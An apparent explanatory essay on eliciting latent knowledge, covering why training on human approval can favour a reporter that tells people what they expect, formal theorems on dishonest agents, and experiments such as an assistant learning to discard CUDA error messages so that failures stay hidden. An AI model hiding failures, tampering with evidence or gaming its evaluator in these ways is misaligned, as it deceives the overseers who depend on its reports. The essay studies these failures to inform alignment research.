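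ARC's suggested fix is to look for the latest common cause of both sensor readings, which would be the glider in flight, whatever had produced it. ARC was not sure that this would work, and said that a detector that could only flag anomalies might be useful but would not solve ELK. If every unfamiliar cause produces the same warning, the evaluator knows not to trust the usual explanation but doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

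### Leaving room for the unknown

Real people are less rigid than the people in the Game of Life. Christiano points out that someone who can't explain Alice's cough can still think that something odd is going on with Alice and making her cough. This reply is worth testing in the emitter example, where we can work out how much it helps.

Suppose people think there is a one-in-a-million chance that the Active region contains something regular that they don't understand. They have no idea how often it would emit a D, so they treat every interval from 1 to 1,000 steps as equally likely. The chance of an unknown thing with an interval of exactly 30 steps is then one in a billion. After four emissions, they should still favour ordinary chance by about 15 to 1. After the fifth, they should favour the unknown thing by about 6 to 1, and after the tenth by about 30 billion to 1. As long as the unknown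 thing keeps repeating itself, a very small allowance for it is enough to overcome the tiny probability in their original model.

The true answer doesn't do as well against the false story. People also gave one chance in a billion to the ten Ds from outside, so after the tenth emission they should find the true, unfamiliar cause only as likely as the false, familiar one. If they had given the unknown one chance in a thousand, they would favour it by 1,000 to 1. The result depends on how much probability they set aside for the unknown before they saw any emissions, and they can't work out from the Ds how much that should have been.

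Even people who reach the right conclusion have learned only that something regular is there. They can usefully predict a D on step 330, but they can't say what would stop the emitter or whether it will ever do anything else. If an event happens only once, they have no pattern to notice.

### Whether narrow questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues think that this kind of ignorance may not matter. They aim for "narrow elicitation", which means getting honest answers to questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was happening. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. They also accept that important events may happen that people cannot ask about.

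They argue that keeping people safe is like keeping the diamond safe. As long as people stay alive and healthy and have time to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions to their future selves. If an AI's plan leads to a world where it is unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong, so people can reject the plan without settling the question.

The remaining questions are about why people look safe on camera. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, or the people on the screen might be automata, or actors ordered to look happy. These scenes look normal only because someone has worked hard to make them look that way. The AI needs to tell people whether the ordinary explanation is true, but it can leave out how the trick works.

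Christiano and colleagues also sketch how people could use such modest answers to choose between plans. A person compares the selves that different plans would lead to tomorrow, and would rather hand decisions over to one who has had dinner than to one who has missed a meal. That future self then chooses a later one in the same way, and so on through a long series of selves who gradually understand more. Small mistakes could add up, but Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it when they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow.

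Christiano himself raised an objection. Suppose an AI's plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. The map c drops the machines, so its output looks like a world in which people are in charge, even though the machines could overpower them at any moment. A person who asks "Are we in control?" might then get a reassuring answer from an honest translator. The machines might even be influencing how people think about the question.

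Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem. He later decided it probably wasn't, though he said he was far from certain. He argues that events we can't understand matter only if they have consequences we can understand. If the machines do harm, then sooner or later someone gets hurt, loses control of something, or reaches a conclusion they would not otherwise have reached, and people can describe all of these.

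Christiano applies this to tiny machines that slightly change how neurons fire so that people end up wanting to make as many paperclips as possible. Each firing looks random, but an AI that understands the plan can tell people that the firings are all biased towards producing more paperclips. People can object to that without knowing how the machines work. One objection is that the AI might know about the machines but not about their effects decades later. Christiano answers that an AI able to cause or prevent such effects must be doing some reasoning about them, and that people need access to that reasoning, not to the concept of a tiny machine. If computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must still predict what those computers will do, and people could ask it about that. He assumes throughout that people have AI help as capable as whatever opposes them.

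The argument works well where people know what they want to protect. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes people who test whether an area is empty by sending a glider through it and seeing whether it comes out on the other side. To keep anything from knocking the glider off course, they build thick walls of still life, which are patterns that don't change. An attacker turns part of a wall into a kind of soup that keeps its cell count steady, and people, who see only the counts, think the wall is intact. A direct translator would report soup in the wall. People would then know that they could no longer trust their experiment, even if they didn't know how soup can regulate itself.

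It works less well when the consequence is itself incredible. The same note gives the example of an AI that forecasts a billion gliders coming out of one patch of soup. The forecast is true because the patch contains glider guns, but people's model gives it a probability of almost zero, even though they know what gliders and soup are. The note's everyday equivalent is a sandcastle that will be built in someone's bedroom by nanotechnology the person doesn't know exists. A narrow question avoids the unfamiliar concept, but the person may still find the answer absurd.

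Christiano and colleagues can reply that people are supposed to trust the reporter because of how its developers trained it, however strange its answers sound. That is reasonable if such a training method exists. But if people still judge answers by whether they approve of them, they will mark down the true forecast about the gliders just as they would a lecture on glider guns.

People also depend heavily on the AI in the paperclip example. Suppose the machines raise the chance that a neuron fires from 50% to 51%. People would have to record about 10,000 firings before they could be reasonably confident that the difference wasn't luck. They would also have to know which neurons to record and which firings favour paperclips. Without the AI's help they would have no reason to look, so the consequences may stay hidden for a long time even though people could understand them.

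### Manipulation that looks like noise

Christiano and colleagues concede that narrow questions miss some harms entirely. From honest answers to such questions, people can learn that everyone is dead even though happy people appear on camera. But they can't tell random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand, because the translation presents both as chance.

One example is a ten-second advertisement chosen by a brilliant marketer whose only goal is more paperclips. Five years after seeing it, a person decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. The person ate well and stayed healthy throughout, and could look back over the five years without finding anything wrong. If the AI asks this future person whether things turned out well, they will say yes.

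More ambitious elicitation might reveal whether something had influenced the person in a way they would not approve of, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that their methods could do this. They propose instead to use the fact that manipulation has to be carefully aimed. The person could have seen any of many advertisements and had no strong preference among them beforehand. In almost all the worlds where the person saw a different one, they think that spending their life on paperclips is a bad idea. The conclusion they reached in the real world is therefore unusual, and people can discount it without finding out how the advertisement worked.

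This method can also go wrong without any manipulation. Suppose that any slight change to the atmosphere people are used to drives them mad, but too gradually for an onlooker to notice. An AI that considered many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them, and would conclude that the sane result was the unusual one. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let a good argument override the majority result, such as the argument that one of these atmospheres is most like the conditions in which people have always lived.

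The method also requires the AI to say what would have happened if the marketer had chosen another advertisement. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether people could get reliable answers to such questions, even from an AI that answered every narrow question honestly.

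## Why approval rewards the answer that looks right

Honest answers to narrow questions would help people a great deal, but developers still have to train a reporter to give them. The usual way is to collect questions, ask people to label the answers, and adjust the reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers depart from the labels. Because the labels reflect what people approve of, if people reject a true answer, a reporter that gives it has a higher loss than one that gives the false answer they expected.

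### A hundred mistakes in a million labels

Suppose developers collect a million cases, each with a video, a list of actions and a "yes" or "no" label for whether the diamond is still in the room. In 100 cases the diamond is gone, but a mechanism missing from people's model of the world makes the camera show it in place, and people confidently label the case "yes". All the other labels are correct. The direct translator answers "no" in those 100 cases and loses a point each time. The human simulator answers "yes" and gets a perfect score.

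The 100 mistakes in a million (0.01%) matter because they follow a pattern that a reporter can learn. Ordinary carelessness would cause far more mistakes, but it affects both reporters equally. If people also press the wrong button at random in 1,000 cases, neither reporter can predict which ones, so both lose about 1,000 points.

| Labels used in training | Points the direct translator loses | Points the human simulator loses |
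|---|---|---|
| 100 confident mistakes | 100 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1,000 random slips | about 1,100 | about 1,000 |
| The 100 cases removed, no slips | 0 | 0 |
| The 100 cases labelled correctly, no slips | 0 | 100 |

Removing the 100 cases only produces a tie between the reporters. The result then depends on the learning method's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some programs over others that fit the data equally well. For example, many methods prefer simpler programs.

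Christiano and colleagues consider this bias a more fundamental obstacle than bad labels. If the bias favoured the direct translator, it would also outweigh a few bad labels. Suppose training penalises complexity, and the human simulator's extra penalty equals the penalty the direct translator would get for disagreeing with 40 confidently mistaken labels. Training then favours the direct translator if there are fewer than 40 such labels, and the human simulator if there are more. Nobody knows how large this margin would be in a real system, or even which reporter it would favour. They cite the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was more concerned about the labels. He expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI, the best way to predict the labels would always involve modelling the person who gave them.

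### Penalising only clear mistakes

Developers can reduce the number of bad labels that count towards the loss. Exact imitation penalises a reporter for any departure from what people said, including their guesses and choice of words. Christiano and colleagues propose a less strict rule, in which developers score an answer A by generating an alternative answer A′. The loss is 1 if people judge A to be unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

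This rule helps when people know they are unsure. The observers in the memory example think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely. A reporter trained to reproduce those even odds would lose points for saying, correctly, that tampering is about 98% likely. Under the softer rule, the observers can't call either explanation clearly worse, so the reporter loses no points for the honest answer.

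Suppose people were unsure in 5,000 of the million cases and guessed, getting half of them wrong. Exact imitation would penalise the direct translator for disagreeing with people's 2,500 wrong guesses and 100 confident mistakes. The softer rule removes the first 2,500 penalties but leaves the other 100, because in those cases people think the true answer is clearly worse. The people who watched ten gliders appear in the Game of Life considered the false explanation about 30 billion times as probable as the true one, so they would mark the true one down without hesitation.

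The rule has another weakness when the reporter answers with a probability. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10% chance of staying in the room and it stayed, people can't call the answer unambiguously wrong, since unlikely things happen. Christiano and colleagues think developers can fix this by drawing one definite course of events from the AI's beliefs and asking the reporter about that. The reporter then answers yes or no, and repeating this many times gives a probability.

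### Caveats, smaller datasets and second looks

To help people notice when they should be unsure, Christiano and colleagues also suggest training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people withhold the label if they can't rule the problem out. They think this task should be fairly easy for an AI that can predict what will happen, what is true and what people will conclude. They don't mind if people withhold many labels, as long as enough cases remain where people can be confident of an error rate of about one in a billion.

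An evaluator needs much less confidence to act on a caveat than to accept an explanation. A report that raises the probability of an event from one in a million to 1 in 10,000 won't make a listener believe it happened. But that doubt is still 100,000 times too large for someone who needs to be wrong less than once in a billion, so a careful evaluator would withhold the label. The loss from false caveats is also bearable. If the critic raised one in 1% of sound cases, people would lose about 10,000 labels and keep 990,000.

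It is hard to train a critic to raise the right caveats. If developers reward it for caveats that people find convincing, it will learn to leave out mechanisms people find absurd. A very capable critic might also be able to make people doubt anything. Christiano and colleagues hope to prevent this with methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

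Using less data would help too. At a rate of 100 mistakes per million, a set of 10,000 labels has about a 37% chance of containing no confident mistakes, and a set of 1,000 about a 90% chance. But some ways of learning from fewer examples would favour the wrong reporter. For example, letting the reporter reuse parts of the predictor would make it easier to learn to imitate people, because the predictor probably already contains a good model of them. The direct translator may also need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translation is complicated.

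Christiano and colleagues also propose looking for the few labels that determine which reporter the model learns. Developers would need some questions, kept out of training, on which the two reporters disagree. They could then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's later answers, to find the examples that push it towards the human simulator's answers. They could discard these examples or relabel them more carefully. Discarding is safer, because relabelling would catch careless errors, but people whose model of the world lacks the mechanism would probably make the same confident mistake again.

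If any of these proposals worked perfectly, it would move the developers from the first row of the table to the third. To reach the bottom row, they need someone who can label the difficult cases correctly.

### Asking the person who operated the vault

Christiano and colleagues consider three ways to find such a person, each meant to fix the failure of the one before. In the simplest, a trusted human operates the vault, tries to fool other humans who are watching, and then labels what happened. The operator has an advantage because they chose the trick. For example, someone can encrypt a message in a moment, while an equally intelligent observer might need an impossibly long time to decipher it.

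The operator who attacks the camera through number 9 of 100 vulnerabilities has the same advantage. An observer who checks three vulnerabilities at random will miss the attack 97% of the time. A reporter that imitates this observer will miss it just as often and lose points for it, while the direct translator will report it.

But training could produce a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer, one who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. This reporter uses only human concepts and reasons with them as well as it can. It might still overlook an attack that the predictor had missed, but the direct translator would get that case wrong too, so the two reporters again score equally on the operator's labels.

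Their answers differ later, when a more capable AI uses the memory attack, which even the thorough reporter misses. A human operator could have carried out this attack only by accident, and would have been surprised to learn that it had worked. Labels from operators therefore cover everything people can think of, which by definition excludes a mechanism missing from their model of the world.

### Teaching the evaluator new science

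The natural response is to expand what people can think of. AI assistants could help them run experiments, develop theories and learn about the effects of memory access. The operator could then plan the memory attack and label it correctly. A reporter limited to the old human concepts would get those cases wrong.

The assistants might mislead people. Researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, mostly by breaking hard tasks into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants explain everything as honestly and clearly as they can.

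Christiano and colleagues object that explanation may be too slow. The predictor acquired its knowledge by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's parameters, each chosen to reduce its errors. People learn from arguments and experiments. There is no reason to think that the two processes need the same resources to acquire the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare training a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with training a system that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second could easily take far more resources.

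Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without any safeguards, because developers under competitive pressure would probably skip a more demanding one. Within that limit, AI-assisted science might supply the missing mechanism in 95 of the 100 difficult cases. In the other five, people would still confidently approve of the wrong answer, so a reporter that imitated these better-informed people would score five points higher than the direct translator.

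Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might defeat this objection by showing that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, about as efficiently. They had not seen such an argument.

### Giving the evaluator the best predictive model

If gradient descent learns faster than people do, people might be able to use what it learns. In a speculative method called imitative generalization, a computer searches through possible changes to a person's world model. It scores each change by estimating how well the person would predict the data after adopting it, then subtracting a penalty if the person finds the change improbable. People then adopt the change that scores best and use their new model to label the difficult cases.

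The memory example shows why this might work and why prediction alone may not be enough. The observers' model badly underestimates how often the diamond will look safe when X occurs. The search can correct this equally well by adding an arrow from X to either "sensors tampered with" or "robber stopped", with a probability of 49% in each case. Both versions predict the same pictures. Unless the data contain some other clue, such as the robber selling the diamond a week later, the choice depends on which change people find less improbable, and they may well prefer to believe that the vault works.

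Christiano and colleagues raise a different objection, ontology mismatch. The model that predicts best may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, or it may keep those names and change what they refer to, which would be worse if nobody noticed. They had hoped that the search would add facts about transistors to people's model and leave the concepts of diamond and robber unchanged. People who adopted a mismatched model could predict the video very well but would not know how to label anything except the video itself.

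Christiano and colleagues think it may not be hopeless for people to match an unfamiliar model of the world to their own. They imagine that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code, a computer to run it on, and a way to watch ourselves in the result. Discovering the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but by running the code we might find in a few years which parts of it correspond to people and chairs. The right match might become obvious. This hope doesn't satisfy Christiano and colleagues, because they want to be able to say how people would recognise the right match for any model. Without such a test, people would be back to training a reporter on examples they could label themselves.

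### Which reporter is simpler?

If better labels can't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, which one training produces depends heavily on the learning method's biases. A bias towards simplicity seems at first to favour the direct translator, because it only has to match human concepts to parts of the AI's model, whereas the human simulator has to contain everything people believe about the world and a procedure for reasoning about it. Developers could even train a separate reporter for a single question, so that it had to translate only a few concepts.

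The direct translator has to become more complicated as the AI's model does, while the human simulator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that outputs the number of people in a room. This might be easy if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but it becomes harder if the predictor uses molecules, then atoms, then fields, because the reporter needs a longer and longer rule to pick out a person. The human simulator doesn't need this rule because it can apply human reasoning to the predicted video.

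The comparison can reverse if each concept takes more bits to translate. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes a million bits to describe the human world model and how to reason with it, and that there are 1,000 concepts to translate. If each concept takes 100 bits, the direct translator needs 100,000 bits and is ten times simpler. If each takes 10,000 bits, it needs ten million and is ten times more complicated. In Christiano and colleagues' analysis of the Game of Life, the description of an object's cells grows in proportion to the object's size, while the rules people use to predict its behavior grow more slowly.

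The human simulator may have a further advantage. An AI that predicts a world with people in it needs to model those people, so the reporter might be able to reuse that model and have almost nothing extra to learn. Christiano and colleagues don't rely on this advantage. They think developers might be able to stop the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people, but that the reporter could still learn a separate one if doing so were simpler than translating.

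Christiano has questioned the simplicity argument. The map from the AI's model to the human one contains a lot of information about the human model. A system that needs to represent human thinking anyway could perhaps store the map and work out most of the human model from it, so the map would add little to the total information stored. But people may have arrived at their world model by looking for a simple one that predicts well, in which case storing that model directly may take less information. Christiano thought it plausible that the bad reporter would be simpler, but he called the argument shaky and wanted to see it tested on detailed examples. He also did not think that human minds work like the tidy models in his argument.

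A preference for speed might work better. To answer even one question, the human simulator may have to run much of the human world model, while the direct translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues point out that looking it up could also be slow if the predictor had, say, ten trillion nodes and the answer depended on a large share of them. They consider this counterexample less conclusive than the others, because carefully chosen questions might make human-style reasoning very slow.

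Another approach is to reward reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor has to compute that a robber takes the diamond before it can compute what the camera will show afterwards, so an honest reporter should be able to answer sooner. But this can fail if the robber first tampers with the camera so well that nobody will ever notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. At that point, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but its fate is still undecided. A reporter rewarded for answering early can therefore say "the diamond is safe" before the theft has taken place.

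### A proof about perfect labels

Friedl and colleagues state the tie as a theorem. They use a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for an agent's decisions and score. The agent answers a question about some variable Y, such as whether a piece of code is correct. An evaluator makes a best guess about Y, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an evaluation simulator, their more general term for a human simulator, gives the answer the evaluator considers most probable.

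They call an evaluator's mistake learnable if, given everything the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. They prove that if such mistakes occur during training, every agent that achieves the best possible score is dishonest, because getting that score requires agreeing with the evaluator even when the evaluator is wrong. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, two of the paper's authors, implies that an agent capable enough to get the best score in a wide range of situations must have an accurate model of its environment. Such an agent therefore gives the worse answer despite knowing the better one, which matches the top row of the table. Mistakes that the agent can't predict may not cause this harm, as in the row with random slips.

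The main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. For example, suppose an engineer labels pieces of code and gets every label right. The agent might learn to say whether code is correct, or it might learn to say what the engineer would think of it, which makes it an evaluation simulator. Both policies get a perfect score in training because they differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data contains no such code. If the training method doesn't favor one agent with a perfect score over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator.

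*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves less than its title suggests. It shows that perfect labels alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. The theorem assumes that the training method is indifferent, so it would not apply to a method that reliably favors direct translators. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine what happens inside the agent as well as its answers.

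Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator has the correct world model, which they describe as too optimistic, so their assumptions leave out an evaluator whose model lacks the relevant mechanism. The evaluator they assume makes mistakes only when it sees too little. In the memory example, it would agree with the AI if it were shown everything the AI sees, unlike the actual observers.

One of the paper's examples comes closer, although it concerns an agent rather than an evaluator. A football referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so his world model has no arrow from whether a player is offside to what the linesmen report, even though their reports are always right. He hears every report and reasons correctly, but still makes wrong decisions. If he were grading an AI's answers about offside, he would confidently mark correct ones wrong.

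Replacing the ideal evaluator with this referee would probably make the results worse for honesty. The proof about learnable mistakes compares the evaluator's verdict with the truth and doesn't depend on why they differ. The main theorem likewise assumes only that the evaluator is right in training and wrong somewhere else.

The other important assumption is that everyone uses the same variables. This holds in the memory example, where the two nets differ only by an arrow, but not for an AI that has no variable for "sick" and tracks only bacteria and tissues. If someone asks this AI whether Alice is sick, the definition of an honest answer refers to the most probable value of a variable that the AI doesn't have. The theorem can't be applied to this case until someone supplies a map between the two models.

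This definition of honesty has two further restrictions that matter for unlikely events. The questions ask for the value of a variable, not the causes of an event, so an explanation counts only if someone has already turned it into a question such as "Did anything tamper with the camera?" The definition also requires a single best guess. An AI that knew about X but had not yet seen the picture would put the chance of tampering at 49%, so its honest answer would be "no".

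### True under some interpretation

Even if developers could guarantee that their reporter only translates what is in the predictor and never reports anything it finds to be false, this would not be enough from a logician's point of view. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what its words refer to. Training searches for an interpretation of the predictor's internal states that makes the teacher's answers true, and there may be many such interpretations.

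For example, the predictor might contain one quantity that tracks whether the diamond is in the room and another that tracks whether the video will convince people that it is. A reporter could take the sentence "the diamond is in the room" to refer to either. Both readings fit the 999,900 labels that people got right, but only the second fits the 100 they got wrong. Training on all million labels therefore favours a reporter that reads the predictor's states accurately but wrongly takes the sentence to mean that the video will convince people.

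When two people translate between their languages, each can correct the other's misunderstanding of a word. Here only the teacher gives feedback, and the predictor has no way to signal that the reporter has misread it.

A reporter could go further by predicting what the teacher will say and building an interpretation that makes those statements true. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation. More examples would eliminate interpretations that fit the labels by accident, but not one designed to match whatever the teacher says.

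The theorem is best taken as an analogy, because it allows an interpretation to use any objects, such as the natural numbers, while a reporter has to work with the states of a particular network. There may be no short rule that connects those states to the teacher's answers in the required way. If so, penalizing complexity could help, provided that the intended interpretation is itself reasonably simple, which Christiano's argument left in doubt.

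One possible remedy is to train the reporter on questions about the predictor as well as questions about diamonds. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks could say what particular parts of the predictor represent, and developers could train the reporter to give the same answers. The reporter would then have to use information about how the predictor works, and it might learn to apply the researchers' methods to parts they had not examined. But if the researchers consistently mistake the quantity that tracks the video for the one that tracks the diamond, the reporter will learn the same mistake.

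## Experiments with simulated evaluators and trained models

Friedl and colleagues prove that a model trained on perfect labels may give people the conclusions they would have reached anyway. Only experiments can show how often this happens and whether rare events make it worse.

A direct test would pair a model that represents some mechanism with a simulated evaluator whose world model lacks it. The evaluator would judge the model's answers, and the experimenters would train the model on those judgments. The mechanism would matter only in a few rare cases, such as the memory attack on the SmartVault. Because the experimenters built the simulated world, they would know what happened in those cases and could check whether the model reported it or gave the answer the evaluator expected.

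None of the experiments below does all of this, though a less prominent experiment might. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues still hoped others would build benchmarks for ELK methods, create models with hidden knowledge to test the methods on, and study whether honesty carries over from easy questions to hard ones.

### Making an evaluator ignorant

The easiest way to simulate an evaluator is to ask a language model to play one, but the model may have learned facts that the evaluator is supposed not to know. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) measured this problem by asking models to rate items as a described person would, while telling them explicitly that this person did not know the relevant facts. It then compared the ratings of real items with those of made-up counterparts. In 88 pairs where the model's knowledge favoured the real item, that item still scored 0.32 higher on average.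 Asking the simulated person whether they know the item doesn't help, because the same model produces that answer.

In a direct test, a simulated evaluator with leaked information about the mechanism would accept true explanations that a real person would reject, so the test would understate the problem.

Researchers can avoid the leak by withholding information from the evaluator or by programming its beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes two experiments that withheld information. In one, by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, by Denison and colleagues, a language model altered a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge, so the evaluator believed the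 model had completed a checklist. Both evaluators lacked evidence and would have judged correctly if they had seen the ghost or the altered file.

### An assistant that hides its error messages

*When Your AIs Deceive You*, by Leon Lang and colleagues, takes the second approach and gives the evaluator explicit beliefs. The evaluator sees a log, *o*, of what an AI assistant did. The belief B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to each sequence of events *s* after reading that log, and G(s) is how much the evaluator would value that sequence if they knew about it. The log therefore seems to be worth

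V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s)

The evaluator compares pairs of logs and usually prefers the one with the higher V, but sometimes chooses the other, especially when the two values are close. The training method assumes that the evaluator saw everything that happened. It therefore treats V as the true value, and the assistant learns to produce logs that look good.

In the main example, the assistant installs a driver for an Nvidia graphics card, which earns 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs use the card for general computation. Success earns another 10 points, and failure loses 5. The assistant can also add a command that discards error messages. If it does and the installation fails, the log shows only the driver installation, just as it would if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures, and in the experiments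 a hidden failure loses one point more than a visible one.

The result depends on how likely CUDA is to install and on the evaluator's suspicion, meaning the probability they give to a hidden failure when the log mentions only the driver. The table gives average values, calculated from the researchers' formulas, for two of the settings they tested.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
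|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, the assistant should try CUDA and log any errors, but it learns to discard them. The evaluator gives a visible failure a total of −4. When a failure is hidden, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped (a total of 1) or hid a failure (a total of −5), so it values the log at −2. Hiding a failure therefore gains the assistant two points. Hiding no longer raises the score once the evaluator believes the probability of a hidden failure is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

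In the second setting, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the assistant should stop. But the evaluator is now so suspicious that it judges an honest decision to stop very harshly. The assistant learns to attempt the installation with full logging, because a visible failure at least proves that the assistant isn't hiding one.

### Why one of the two failures must occur

The researchers call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. To define them, they measure how far the evaluator overestimates what happened, averaged over everything the assistant might do, and measure underestimation in the same way. Then, for any policy (a rule for choosing actions),

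apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better to the evaluator. It shows overjustification if the evaluator underestimates it less but it actually performs worse.

Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the truly best policy. By the equation above, it must then have more overestimation or less underestimation than the truly best policy. It shows deceptive inflation if overestimation is higher and overjustification if underestimation is lower, and it may show both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the evaluator makes an unlimited number of comparisons.

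In a small-scale run of the training, a simulated evaluator compared all 28 pairs of distinct event sequences, a program learned a reward function from the comparisons, and another program found the best policy for that reward. In the CUDA example, the assistant changed its behaviour at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In a similar example with Python packages, the theory was wrong in only four of the settings tested.

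The evaluator in these examples knows that an assistant can discard error messages and would recognise a hidden failure if they saw one, so they lack only evidence. But the theorem allows the evaluator to have any beliefs, including ones that give the truth zero probability, so the same equations can describe a mechanism missing from the evaluator's model. An evaluator who had never heard of discarding error messages would have a suspicion of zero. Discarding errors would then seem to be worth 6 points in the first setting and 2 in the second, making it look like the best choice in both, although it is the worst in the second.

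The paper also considers an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the assistant behaves and how its environment works. This evaluator judges every policy correctly, even from incomplete logs. If the assistant always discarded errors, the ideal evaluator would interpret every missing CUDA message as a failure and give the policy its true value of 3 points. An evaluator with no concept of discarded error messages can't make this correction, however many logs they read.

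CUDA fails often in these experiments, half the time in one setting and nine times out of ten in the other. If it failed only once in a hundred attempts and the evaluator's suspicion were 50%, discarding errors would seem to be worth 10.87 points and logging them 10.85. A method that always found the best-looking policy would still discard the errors. Real training on a limited number of inconsistent ratings might not detect a difference of 0.02, so the rarity of an event could protect against discarding errors if nothing else is pushing the assistant towards it.

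### When developers know what the evaluator believes

If developers knew that the evaluator was only guessing about the missing CUDA message, they could account for this when interpreting the feedback. The researchers tested this approach in four settings, two with CUDA and two with Python packages. Ordinary training found the wrong policy in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three.

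The corrected method failed in the first CUDA setting because the feedback could not single out the true reward function. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are turned on or off. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, a false reward function could add 100 points to a success with error messages off and subtract 100 from a success with them on without changing the expected value of any log. No amount of feedback could rule out this function, and an assistant trained on it would turn error messages off. The second CUDA setting has the same kind of ambiguity, and the researchers attribute their success there to luck.

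This correction also requires developers to know the evaluator's probability for every possible sequence of events, but real evaluators don't have all these probabilities. Lang and Forré therefore assume that people think about a limited set of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security vulnerability. The evaluator gives each feature a value, and the rating is the sum of those values, each multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present.

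To interpret ratings in this way, developers need to know:

- which features the evaluator cares about;
- how strongly each feature is really present in everything the AI might do;
- how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present in what they see;
- any restrictions on what the evaluator could value.

The last item can be as broad as "anything is possible". Developers have to know what the beliefs are, even if the beliefs are incorrect.

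Lang and Forré give the example of an evaluator who reads four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator never believes that any block has a vulnerability, the ratings don't show whether the evaluator likes or hates vulnerabilities. Developers could conclude that vulnerabilities are desirable without contradicting any rating.

The problem disappears if the evaluator also rates a fifth block and notices its vulnerability. Suppose valid code is worth 1 point to the evaluator and a vulnerability subtracts 10. The evaluator rates the block with the missed vulnerability 1 and the block with the noticed one −9. Developers who know what the evaluator believed about each block can infer from the difference that a vulnerability subtracts 10 points. They can then correct the first rating to −9, even though the evaluator never discovers the mistake.

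Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about what the evaluator values. In general, if developers can't restrict what the evaluator might value, completeness requires that they can write the true features of everything the AI might do as a weighted sum of the feature beliefs behind the ratings. Restrictions on what the evaluator might value can help make a model complete. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator sees the grid only from below. The evaluator's ratings wouldn't expose a false reward function that adds a point for pressing in one position and subtracts a point for pressing in its mirror image. If developers assume that mirror images are equally valuable, they rule out this reward function and remove the ambiguity.

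The evaluator in the code example sees all the code but misses the vulnerability because they lack skill, or perhaps because they have never heard of that kind of attack. The calculation is the same either way, so it is promising for cases where the evaluator's model of the world lacks a mechanism. People who approve of a picture from the SmartVault after a memory attack still know that they dislike tampering, and their ratings of cruder attacks can reveal this. They don't need to understand transistors for developers to correct their approval.

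The second item in the list is the difficult one, because developers have to know that the memory attack really was tampering. Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data. Its internal features might be rich enough for a linear map, which only multiplies features by fixed weights and adds them up, to translate them into the evaluator's features. The same map would have to work both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believed happened. If such a map exists, and the feedback leaves no ambiguity in the foundation model's features, developers can recover the evaluator's values without writing down the evaluator's own features.

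A richer set of features leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own set, and usually needs more feedback. Four well-chosen ratings can be enough for four features, while ten thousand independent features could need ten thousand ratings. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they present this use of foundation models as a preliminary idea for others to test. The idea also depends on the foundation model's features for tampering covering the memory attack, so that the translation reports the attack correctly. A direct translator would have to report rare attacks correctly even when people can't label them.

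### Correct answers inside models that give wrong ones

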